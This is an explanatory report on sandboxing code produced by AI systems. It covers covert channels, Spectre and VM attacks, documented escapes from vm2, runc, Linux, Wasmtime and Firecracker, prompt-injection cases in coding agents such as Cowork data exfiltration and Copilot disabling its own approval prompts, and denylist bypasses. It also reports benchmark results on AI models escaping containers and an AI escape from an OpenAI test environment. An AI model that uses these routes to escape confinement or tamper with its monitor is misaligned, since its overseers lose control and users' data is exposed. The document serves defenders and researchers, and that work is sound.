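Suppose the sales program and an attacker's program run in separate sandboxes on the same processor core. The sales program divides its 10 seconds into slots of 10 milliseconds. It computes as hard as it can for a whole slot to send a 1 and sleeps for the slot to send a 0. The attacker's program keeps timing a small calculation of its own, which takes longer when the sales program is busy. Each slot carries one bit, so the channel carries 100 bits per second, or 1,000 bits in one run. That is enough to send twelve monthly totals of 32 bits each, which take 384 bits.

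Other programs also use the processor, so the attacker will misread some slots. If the attacker misreads a random fraction p of them, the most that each slot can carry is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

With p = 0.1, C is about 0.53, and the channel carries 53 bits per second. With p = 0.49, barely better than guessing, it carries one bit every 35 seconds. Noise slows the channel but closes it only at p = 0.5, when the sales program's behaviour has no effect on what the attacker measures.

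The sales program can leak information this way without breaking any of its four rules. No monitor can catch the leak exactly, because information flow isn't a safety property.

A side channel works through the same effects as a covert channel but needs no cooperating sender. The untrusted program measures these effects while another program, the victim, reveals information through its ordinary work. Side channels therefore threaten data that the untrusted program was never given, whereas covert channels threaten data that the operator gave it.

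An operator can try to keep the receiver from measuring time. In 1975, Steven Lipner considered giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, as the instruction count in some WebAssembly runtimes does. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Lipner wasn't sure the idea could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. He also concluded that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

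Giving programs a less precise clock adds less overhead but doesn't close the channel. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) gives an example involving a cache, a small store of recently used data that is faster than main memory. On a 3 GHz processor, finding data in the fastest cache instead of the next one saves about 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds. A clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds can't show that difference, but 334 repetitions add up to more than a tick. If the operator makes the clock 100 times coarser, the attacker needs about 33,000 repetitions, and each bit takes 100 times as long to extract. McIlroy and colleagues argue that nearly every processor optimisation leaks in this way, because an optimisation that stopped working after a few repetitions would hardly be useful.

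The remaining option is to stop sharing the hardware. If the sales program has a processor core to itself, it no longer slows a neighbouring program by competing for that core, but the two may still share a larger cache and the connection to main memory. Running the sales program on a separate machine ends that sharing too, but leaves much of the machine idle.

### Spectre

Spectre is a family of attacks, made public in January 2018, that can reveal data a program's logic never allows anyone to read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains the cause. A processor may have to wait several hundred cycles for a value from main memory. If an "if" depends on that value, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to its earlier state. But the discarded work leaves traces in shared hardware, such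 as the contents of the cache, and a program can detect them by timing.

Suppose a program stops if a cell number is past the end of a table and otherwise reads the cell. Under the program's logic, no run reads past the end. But the processor may wrongly guess the result of the check and briefly read past the end anyway, leaving traces that can depend on the secret it read.

Spectre undermines the confidentiality that many checkers seem to guarantee. The eBPF verifier approves a packet filter because a test comes before the read, and some WebAssembly runtimes insert a similar test before each memory access. A proof that the test works is correct about the program's logic, but the processor can briefly run past the test. The processor discards forbidden writes before they reach memory, so Spectre doesn't break the policy against writing to the boot sector.

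McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's V8 engine, concluded that untrusted code can use Spectre to read all the memory of the process it runs in. They wrote that on current hardware this defeats all confidentiality that a programming language enforces, and that no known software defence is comprehensive. Their test programs leaked more than 1,000 bytes per second in C++ and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock.

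They tried many defences before reaching this view. Blocking guesses at every branch made a JavaScript benchmark run 2.8 times slower. Masking every WebAssembly address, much as software fault isolation does, slowed execution by 10–20%. Masking helps because it is plain arithmetic, with no branch for the processor to guess. They proved a related defence correct in a simplified model of a processor, but it covers only one variant of Spectre. None of the defences they could think of stopped another variant, in which the processor briefly works with an out-of-date value from memory. The defences they did have were also fragile, and an engineer unwittingly removed some of them by adding an optimisation to V8's compiler.

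Chrome's developers first made its clocks less precise and disabled a form of shared memory that programs could use to build a precise clock. They then moved code from different websites into different processes, where the hardware and operating system separate one site's memory from another's. An operator who runs generated code as WebAssembly can likewise keep passwords, keys and other customers' data out of the process that runs it.

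Some cloud services still run several customers' programs in one process because it is cheaper. In August 2026, *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* reported an attack on one such service, Cloudflare Workers. The attacking program used messages from another computer as its clock, so restricting the clocks inside the sandbox didn't prevent the attack. It read an authentication token from a victim program that the researchers had placed there. The leak ran at 12 bits per second with 99.6% accuracy, fast enough to read a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds. SC Media's *Researchers demonstrate faster remote Spectre attack against Cloudflare Workers* adds that Cloudflare took part in the research, has since strengthened the isolation, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the past three years.

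### Virtual machines and the kernel

Separate processes, and even separate virtual machines, still share a processor, including its branch predictor, which stores the history the processor uses to make predictions. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a program inside a virtual machine influences the predictions the processor makes while running the host's software. They targeted QEMU, which manages virtual machines on KVM.

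SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports a leak of 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. The researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Reading a 256-bit key at 32 bytes per second takes one second, so they presumably spent most of that time finding it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists AMD's Zen processors, related chips from Hygon, and several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer, as affected. The fix makes the processor clear its branch predictor after a virtual machine runs and before the host program that manages it resumes. Hosts that run two threads on one core at the same time may need further protection. The published attack was on QEMU, but Firecracker also manages its microVMs from an ordinary process on top of KVM, so its operators should install the fix too.

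The hypervisor's design matters. Solar Designer (2025), in a message to a security mailing list, quotes an explanation of why Xen, a rival to KVM, did not have the problem. Under KVM, a request from a virtual machine often causes QEMU to run immediately on the same processor. Xen passes such requests through queues, which makes this much less likely.

Fixes of this kind don't always work. In August 2026, researchers at MIT presented TONTOU, an attack that exploits the brief gap between a processor cleaning its predictor and next using it. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that on an AMD Zen 2 machine, the researchers read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, at about five bytes per second. AMD released a patch, but Intel plans no further defence, saying a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

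Branch Target Reuse followed a month later. It relies on branch predictions that the processor has stored from code that no longer exists. According to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, it read kernel memory at about eight bytes per second on recent Intel processors. On Linux, the attack uses classic BPF, an older relative of eBPF that Linux uses for the system-call filters in containers, so blocking ordinary users from eBPF doesn't prevent it. Linux now has fixes. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which a sandbox for generated code allows.

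At these rates, a time limit is a useful defense. In 10 seconds, a program that leaks 32 bytes per second can read only 320 bytes, and it has to find the secret first. But an attacker who returns to the same machine can continue the search. The attack on Cloudflare Workers pieced together one memory address over 10 consecutive redeployments of the attacking program.

### Proving that timing reveals nothing

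seL4's proof of confidentiality leaves out timing. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that an operating system should prevent leaks through time as it already prevents unauthorised access to memory, and describes a version of seL4 that tries to do so on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel divides large caches between programs, so that neither can affect the other's part. When it switches programs, it resets the hardware that it can't divide, such as the branch predictor.

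The reset itself can leak information. If it takes between 20 and 50 microseconds depending on what the first program did, the second program could learn something about the first from the delay. To prevent this, the kernel always waits until 60 microseconds have passed before starting the second program.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) develop a way to prove that one program can't affect another's timing. The method doesn't need exact timings for every instruction, which processor makers rarely publish. However complicated the timings are, they depend on the state of the hardware, including the caches and the predictors. The papers add that hidden state to their model of the machine. If the first program can't change any part of it that affects the second program's speed, the second program's timing can't depend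 on the first. This turns a question about time into one about storage, which seL4's existing proofs already deal with.

The result holds for hardware that lets the operating system divide or reset everything that affects timing. Outsiders can hardly check this for a commercial processor. McIlroy and colleagues point out that the designs are closed and contain guarded intellectual property, and a single forgotten buffer would be enough to create a timing channel. The approach is still an advance because it specifies exactly what chip designers must provide.

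### What an allowed service can reach

Most sandboxes for generated code have some permitted connection to the outside, which attackers will usually find easier to use than a timing channel. Lampson's rule for this case is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. Otherwise, the first program can use the second to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

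Suppose the operator lets the sales program contact only one service, which supplies exchange rates. If that service fetches its rates from any web address the caller names, the program can in effect contact the whole web. Allowing access to a service therefore allows the program to use everything the service will do on request. Similarly, a rule that allows connections to a large website where anyone can open an account doesn't distinguish between the user's account and an attacker's.

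A program can send data out of a sandbox even by looking up an address. To find the computer behind a domain name, a machine may have to pass the name to a server that belongs to the name's owner, and the program can put data such as sales figures in the name. NVIDIA therefore recommends that sandboxed agents use only designated, trusted lookup services, alongside a short list of permitted destinations. The lookup service would also have to refuse unfamiliar names, because otherwise it would forward the data in them.

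Sandboxed code can also act outside its sandbox through services on the same computer. Docker, for example, relies on a background service with wide powers over the host. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found that the coding agents Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this service from inside their sandboxes. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process but not the work the service did on the agent's behalf.

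### Output that does harm later

That was one of seven findings that Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published in July 2026. The others concerned Cursor, Codex and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, so it didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

A typical sandbox for a coding agent lets it change files only inside the project folder, much as the sales program can write only to `out`. But developers' tools also read settings from that folder. Some settings contain commands, which the tools may run automatically with all of the user's permissions. An agent that follows planted instructions can write such a setting without breaking the sandbox's rules.

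Some findings had other causes. One sandbox allowed every operation except those on a forbidden list, and the list was incomplete. Another tool approved a command because its name sounded harmless, although certain options let the command do more than read.

The makers of Cursor and Codex fixed the problems in their products. Google accepted the two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because an attack requires the user to trust a malicious project. That seems a weak reason, since developers routinely open unfamiliar projects. Google didn't patch the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers between programs, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the fixes suggest that the flaws were real.

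Cohen and colleagues go further and write that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Taken literally, that would apply to any useful program, since someone or something has to read its results. The risk depends on what the reading program lets the file do. An image viewer that opens `chart.png` should only display it, while a development tool may run a settings file as a program.

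Cohen and colleagues suggest running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, which extends Lampson's rule from programs that the agent calls to programs that read its files. They also suggest requiring approval before an agent changes any file that can trigger a command. For the sales program, the operator could go further and accept only twelve numbers, then have trusted software draw the chart, which would leave no file for another tool to misinterpret.

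### What k bits can carry

Restricting the output also limits how much a program can reveal. An output of k bits has at most 2^k possible values, so a reader can use it to sort the possible secrets into at most 2^k groups. Suppose the secret is a random key of n bits. The reader has one best guess for each possible output, so the guess can be right for at most 2^k of the 2^n possible keys. Seeing the output therefore raises the reader's chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2^n to at most 2^k in 2^n.

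This holds for every program, so nobody has to read the code to confirm it. It also covers secrets the program obtains through Spectre, provided that data can leave the sandbox only through the program's output.

The operator has to count everything an outsider can observe. The twelve totals carry 384 bits, and on Linux the program's exit status adds 8 more. If the outsider can tell to the nearest millisecond when the program stopped, the 10,000 possible times within the 10-second limit add about 13 bits. The total is around 405 bits, more than enough to leak a 256-bit key. The harness can remove the 13 timing bits by always delivering the result after exactly 10 seconds, as Lampson's approach would suggest, but then every user has to wait that long.

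The bound of k bits applies to each run, so m runs can reveal up to m × k bits. A program that outputs only yes or no could reveal a 256-bit key in 256 runs. The bound also gives little protection to small secrets, because one bit is enough to reveal whether sales exceeded a million.

The harm from acting on the output has no similar bound. Suppose a company's payment system uses a generated program to decide whether an invoice is genuine, and pays if the answer is yes. The answer reveals at most one bit about the company's records, but a false "yes" can cost the full amount of the invoice. Lampson's customer could at least use a wrong result as evidence in a claim for compensation. Here, the company has already paid by the time anyone looks at the evidence, unless it checks the answer first.

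## How have software sandboxes been broken?

Most sandbox escapes exploit a component that behaves differently from what the designers assumed. The table lists well-documented flaws by the component that failed. A CVE number identifies each flaw in public databases. The severity score, from 0 to 10, reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows, not how often anyone has used it.

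| Component that failed | Flaw | Software | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript barrier | CVE-2022-36067 | vm2 | 10.0 | 3.9.11 (August 2022) |
| Python barrier | CVE-2025-5120 | smolagents | 10.0 | 1.17.0 (May 2025) |
| Functions supplied to WebAssembly | CVE-2025-68668 | n8n | 9.9 | 2.0.0 (December 2025) |
| Container runtime | CVE-2024-21626 | runc | 8.6 | 1.1.12 (January 2024) |
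| Shared kernel | CVE-2022-0185 | Linux | 8.4 | 5.16.2 (January 2022) |
| WebAssembly compiler | CVE-2023-26489 | Wasmtime | 9.9 | 6.0.1 (March 2023) |
| Virtual machine monitor | CVE-2019-18960 | Firecracker | 9.8 | 0.19.1 (December 2019) |

### Barriers inside a language

Some applications run untrusted code in the same language runtime as their own code and try to hide dangerous objects from the untrusted code. vm2, a popular library, did this for JavaScript on servers. It tried to put a proxy, a stand-in that checks each use, in front of every host object that the untrusted code could receive. A single object without a proxy was enough to let the code escape, because a JavaScript program can follow links from one object to others.

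In 2022, researchers at the security company Oxeye found a way for untrusted code to escape vm2, a JavaScript sandbox. A JavaScript program on a server can choose how to display the chain of function calls that led to an error. When untrusted code did this, the runtime gave it objects describing those calls that came directly from the host. vm2's maintainer fixed the flaw, but researchers kept finding others, and he ended the project in July 2023. He later resumed it, and in January 2026 he had to fix another escape, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

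Python objects have similar links. smolagents, a Hugging Face library for building AI agents, can run a model's Python code in its own interpreter, which permits only chosen modules. But a permitted module may contain references to other modules, and the 2025 flaw let an attacker use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host.

The barrier holds only if a program cannot start with the objects it is given and, by obtaining one object from another, reach one that can act on the host. Proving this requires a complete list of which objects can be obtained from which, and full-sized languages gain new features every year. Nobody has such a proof for JavaScript or Python, so the methods now available would not have ruled out either flaw.

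Compiling the interpreter to WebAssembly removes much of this difficulty, but a program can still reach the host through functions that the surrounding software supplies. n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, had this flaw when it ran Python through Pyodide. A user who could edit a workflow could run commands on the host with n8n's own permissions, without breaking out of WebAssembly's memory. A valid correctness proof for the WebAssembly compiler would not have prevented this.

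### Starting a container

runc is the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. It needs the host's privileges to do this, so for a moment it works on both sides of the boundary.

The 2024 flaw involved a file descriptor, a number that a process uses to refer to a file or folder it has already opened. Rashidi explains that runc left open a descriptor for a folder on the host, which a crafted container could use to reach the host's files. Namespaces restrict which files a process can find by name, but they don't affect a folder that is already open. An operator who had made only `sales.csv` and `out` visible would still have been exposed.

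In November 2025, runc's maintainers fixed three more flaws, all of high severity (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881), in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3. Before the fixes, runc used a path without making sure that it still led to the expected file. If an attacker replaced the file with a link at the right moment, runc could mount or write to something else with the host's privileges.

To exploit these flaws, an attacker generally has to influence how a container starts, for example through a malicious image. A generated script inside a running container can't normally do that, but a coding agent that writes build files and starts its own containers can.

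The 2024 flaw could not occur if every open file descriptor referred to something the policy allows when the first untrusted instruction runs. This property is easy to state, but nobody has proved it for runc. A proof would need an accurate model of Linux's file system, in which another process can rename a file between any two steps. The 2025 flaws depended on that kind of interference.

### The shared kernel

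The Linux flaw from January 2022 was a mistake in one subtraction. The kernel was collecting settings for a file system in a buffer of 4,096 bytes. If the buffer already held s bytes, the kernel accepted new text as long as its length was at most

4,096 − 2 − s

This works while s is at most 4,094. If s is 4,095, the answer should be −1, but the kernel used numbers that can't be negative, so the answer wrapped around to 2^64 − 1. Text of any length then passed the check, and the kernel wrote past the end of the buffer. Researchers showed that a program in a container could use this to take over the host.

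The attack needed an administrator-level permission, which an ordinary program could get by creating a private user namespace. Docker's default system-call filter blocked that step. Kubernetes didn't apply the filter by default, so a program that was harmless under Docker could be dangerous in the same kind of container under Kubernetes.

A proof of memory safety would have exposed the mistake, and a bounded model checker could plausibly find it if applied to that function. A check for integer overflow might have missed it, because unsigned wrap-around is legal in C. The seL4 kernel has a proof of memory safety, but one for all of Linux is far out of reach. The eBPF verifier's faults show that even a heavily studied part of the Linux kernel can contain exploitable errors.

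Under gVisor or in a microVM, an attacker who takes over the kernel that the program calls still has another barrier to cross.

### Compiling WebAssembly

Wasmtime runs WebAssembly programs outside the browser. Its 2023 flaw came from an optimisation in its compiler for x86 processors. A WebAssembly address has 32 bits, so if a program multiplies a number by 8 and uses the result as an address, Wasmtime must discard any higher bits. For example, 536,870,912 × 8 is 2^32, which becomes address 0.

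x86 processors can multiply by 8 as part of a memory access. The compiler took advantage of this but forgot to discard the extra bits, so the same program would access memory 4 GiB past the start of its block. With larger numbers, it could reach about 34 GiB past the start. Wasmtime's default guard region ended about 6 GiB past the start, and the program could read or write anything between the two. On a server with many sandboxes in one process, that might include another customer's memory.

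Existing proof methods do apply here. vWasm's theorem rules out this kind of error in its own compiler, and a checker like VeriWasm is designed to reject compiled code that contains it. Researchers later built Crocus, which verifies a compiler's translation rules one at a time, and used it to reproduce this bug in Wasmtime's compiler. Compiler correctness is well suited to proof because the source and target languages have exact definitions and the rule about addresses is simple.

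### Virtual machine monitors

A virtual machine monitor is the host program that runs a virtual machine and imitates its devices, such as disks and network cards. It has to process whatever requests the software inside the virtual machine sends.

Firecracker's 2019 flaw was in its code for a direct connection between guest and host. An incorrect bounds check let a malicious guest read and write some of the monitor's own memory, but only if the operator had enabled the connection. Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but code that shares memory with a guest has to bypass some of the compiler's checks.

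Larger monitors still have such flaws. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG exploited a memory error in VMware ESXi to run code across the boundary between customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) puts the prize at $200,000. One entry against a coding agent at the same contest earned $30,000. The prizes suggest the organisers consider a monitor much harder to break than a coding agent.

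The bounded checks that Amazon now runs on parts of Firecracker are well suited to catching errors like the one from 2019. SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine would prevent the main harm when one customer attacks another, even if the attacker took over the monitor. They protect the host's own files less well.

### Network filters

Anthropic publishes a sandbox for running agents on a developer's own computer, which limits network access to a list of allowed domains. According to its documentation, an empty list blocked all network access. But the code turned on the network filter only if the list had at least one entry, so an empty list left access unrestricted. A single test with an empty list would have caught the bug, as would a proof that the code matched the documentation. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16.

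Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a filter that allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to work. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor found that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to that service with an attacker's key, which put the files in the attacker's account (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

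Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the fix, a second filter inside the virtual machine that passes requests only if they carry that session's own token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

In October 2026, researchers at the startup AIR reported a way around the filter in Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs untrusted code in Firecracker microVMs. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a program inside the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While processing the certificate, that server contacts an address the attacker controls and passes on the stolen information, so the sandbox itself never communicates with the attacker.

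AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a fix. Vercel hadn't commented when Smalley's article appeared. By then, AIR had found no evidence of real attacks but couldn't rule them out. The article gives no severity score.

Both attacks would have succeeded even against a filter proved to allow only listed destinations. To rule them out, the operator would also have to prove what an approved server does in response to any request, and that server usually belongs to someone else. A more practical defence is to keep valuable data out of the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall on the host that adds passwords and keys to approved requests after they leave the microVM. The program can't leak those credentials, but it can still leak data inside the sandbox, such as the sales figures.

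### What failed in Claude Cowork

On a Mac, Cowork runs generated code in a Linux virtual machine. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that code in this virtual machine could read and write files all over the Mac. They named the attack SharedRoot.

*Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports researchers' account of how an agent could escape its virtual machine without a hypervisor failure. Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, with write access, but only root, the administrator account inside the virtual machine, could see those files. The agent ran as an ordinary user, so the guest's Linux kernel was the barrier between it and the Mac user's files. A flaw in that kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary user become root, and from there the agent could reach whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including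 cloud passwords and keys.

The guest kernel of a microVM is not normally part of the trusted computing base, but Cowork's designers shared the whole disk with the virtual machine, so the safety of the user's files depended on that kernel. Anthropic had written in May that nothing on the host was visible inside the virtual machine except the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder. According to the researchers, this was true for an ordinary user inside the virtual machine but not for root.

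Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that the kernel flaw has a severity of 7.8 and was fixed in mid-June, more than a month before the researchers published. Installing the fix blocks this attack, but Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that similar flaws regularly appear in Linux, so the next one would make the attack possible again. The researchers recommend sharing only the folders that the user has connected, so that an attacker who became root could read nothing else.

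Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* notes that anyone who runs it locally is still exposed unless they take further precautions. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running local sessions.

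Anthropic had also rejected an earlier report about Cowork on Windows. Researchers at Armadin found a way to run commands as root in the sandbox and remove its network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw with the same requirement. Cowork didn't check whether the virtual machine's disk image had been altered before starting it, so malicious software on the Mac could plant code in the image that persisted across restarts.

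Anthropic's reply has some merit in those cases, since software that already runs as the user can usually open the user's files without Cowork. It doesn't apply to SharedRoot, because SharedRoot starts with code inside the sandbox, which the sandbox is meant to confine.

Checking the configuration could have ruled out SharedRoot, but no proof about the hypervisor would have, because the operator had granted the access. The list of shared folders is finite and fixed before the agent starts, so a program needs only a fraction of a second to compare it with the folders the user has connected.

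### Coding tools that trust a project

Coding agents also have weaknesses in the software that decides when to use the sandbox or ask for permission. CVE-2025-53773, a flaw with a severity of 7.8, affected GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022. Planted instructions could lead the agent to edit a project settings file so that the tool stopped asking for approval. This violates the requirement that a program be unable to tamper with its own monitor. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, in Visual Studio 17.14.12.

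When a developer opens an unfamiliar project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool asks whether they trust the folder. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the developer answered (CVE-2025-59536, severity 8.8). Until version 2.0.65, a malicious project could also send out data, including the developer's Anthropic keys, before the developer answered (CVE-2026-21852, severity 7.5).

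Anthropic explains that Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands to run automatically. The company fixed the problem by making Claude Code read the settings only after the developer had accepted the project.

"No command from the project runs before the developer accepts it" is a safety property, and a monitor with two states can enforce it. Proving that a tool has this property is also realistic, provided the proof covers every place where the tool reads a file. The proof would not show that the developer's decision to trust a project is wise.

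### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents for the first time. According to Rashidi's summary of the rules, contestants had to exploit the agent during ordinary use, through something they controlled, such as a web page or a project. Attacks that required the user to switch off permissions didn't count, nor did persuading the model to produce forbidden text, unless the text led to a breach of a security boundary.

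Contestants broke all three of the main targets:

- OpenAI's Codex. One entry exploited a failure to make special characters in its input harmless and earned $40,000. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) also reports that Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs ran code on the host through Codex.
- Cursor. Two entries succeeded. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results* (2026) credits one of them to Le Duc Anh Vu of Viettel Cyber Security, who earned $30,000.
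- Claude Code. Two teams demonstrated working attacks, but both used flaws that someone had already reported. The same happened to an entry against the Claude Desktop application.

Across the whole contest, the organisers paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, most of them in other kinds of software. There were too few entries to rank the three agents. A known flaw that still works remains a danger to users, even if it earns a contestant less.

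Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three agents to overly powerful developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users. The company's Zero Day Initiative ran the contest, so it had seen the attacks in detail. Neither cause is a memory error, so proving memory safety would not have removed either one.

### Lists of forbidden commands

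Many developers try to restrict an agent with a denylist, a list of commands it may not run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) tested how well such lists work. Suppose a denylist is meant to stop an agent from reading `project.env`, which contains passwords, and blocks the usual commands for displaying a file. If it doesn't block `cp`, which copies files, the agent can still in effect read the file by copying its contents somewhere else.

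The study defines a bypass by comparing two sets. Let O(L) be the operations that the list is trying to prevent on a given machine, such as reading a file, and O(c) the operations that a command c can perform there. If the list allows c, then c is a bypass whenever

O(L) ∩ O(c) ≠ ∅

so that the two sets have at least one operation in common. The researchers' software, ShellSieve, finds O(c) by experiment. A language model reads the command's documentation and proposes an operation that the command might perform. The software then runs the command in a sandbox and checks whether the expected effect occurred, so a wrong guess by the model doesn't count as a bypass.

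Rashidi reports that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 denylists from the software-sharing site GitHub were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list counted as fragile if even one bypass worked, so the figures don't show how often agents get past these lists in practice. A fragile list may still prevent some accidents, but it is a poor defence against an attacker, who can use the same method to search for a missing entry.

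Denylists fail because they block specific commands, and other commands can often produce the effect the operator wants to prevent. The set of installed commands also varies between machines. Because the command line is a programming language, a program can assemble a forbidden command while it runs, without that command appearing in the text the filter checks. The same construction as for the boot sector shows that no algorithm can decide, for all such code, whether it will ever read a given file.

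A proof can't supply the commands missing from a list, but the operator can enforce the same rule where files are opened, because every command that reads a file must open it through the kernel. If the operator leaves `project.env` out of the sandbox, `cp` can't copy it, and the rule also holds for commands that nobody has thought of.

### How much a second layer helps

Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If one barrier stands behind the other, the attacker must get through both, and the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the barriers guard different exits, the attacker needs to get through only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%.

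A microVM and a network filter mostly block different escape routes. When Vercel announced a $1 million challenge to hackers, it noted that code can escape containment through one overlooked network path without crossing the boundary of its virtual machine. A stronger hypervisor would not close that path.

Cowork appeared to have two barriers, a guest kernel and then a hypervisor, but the shared disk bypassed the hypervisor for the user's files, so one kernel flaw was enough to reach them. In contrast, Docker's default filter, a simple extra layer, stopped an attack using the 2022 Linux flaw that the kernel would have allowed.

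Older layers also seem more reliable. Anthropic reported in May that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters in its products had been dependable, and that the piece that failed was a network filter it had written itself. SharedRoot, which came later, also left the hypervisor intact. Mature components have been attacked and repaired for years, while each company tends to write its own software to connect them.

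Official advice favours hypervisors over containers for separating programs that don't trust each other. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on containers in February 2024, which covers building containers only from trusted software and protecting the data they can reach, among other topics (LexisNexis, 2024). In its broader cloud guidance, the centre places more confidence in separation by a hypervisor with hardware support than by containers alone. Microsoft states that on Windows, "only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary" (quoted in raesene, 2022, *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*).

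For the sales program, following this advice would mean running it in a fresh microVM with a copy of `sales.csv`, an empty `out` folder and no network connection. A flaw in the guest kernel could then expose only what the program could already read. To reach the user's other files, an attacker would also need a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or the hypervisor, or a program on the host that uses whatever appears in `out` without checking it.

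## Can AI systems find and use sandbox escapes?

AI systems can exploit many known weaknesses in containers. In July 2026, AI agents also found new flaws in real software and used them to escape a test environment at OpenAI. The ability to exploit known weaknesses is easier to measure, because a tester can plant one in a container and count how often a model escapes.

### A benchmark with planted weaknesses

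SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, is a benchmark of this kind with 18 container tasks. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of a file outside the container but inside the virtual machine around it.

Four tasks involve Kubernetes and related tools, eight involve the container's settings or the software that starts it, and six involve the Linux kernel. A security specialist rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an expert would need. Level 1 covers obvious mistakes that take less than 10 minutes to exploit, while level 5 tasks take an hour or two. Two other specialists rated the tasks independently and rarely differed from the first by more than one level.

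The model is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness the container has. It can run any command, usually as the container's administrator, but it has no search tool. Each model ran each task five times. The first round limited each run to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In that round, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in about 40% of runs at level 3. The paper reports no successes at levels 4 and 5. Many runs cost about a dollar.

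Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model what the weakness was, to separate finding a weakness from using it. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Opus 4.5 could evidently use some weaknesses it had failed to find.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before using all its tokens.

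Models also found four unintended ways to reach the file, including a default password on the virtual machine. The specialists who designed this sandbox test had missed all four, and closed them.

### Newer models and a higher limit

Soon after publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The table compares them with the two leading models from the first round.

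| Model | Token limit | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
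| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

These figures come from the paper's full results, which differ slightly from its main text. They include two successes for Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task, where the text reports none.

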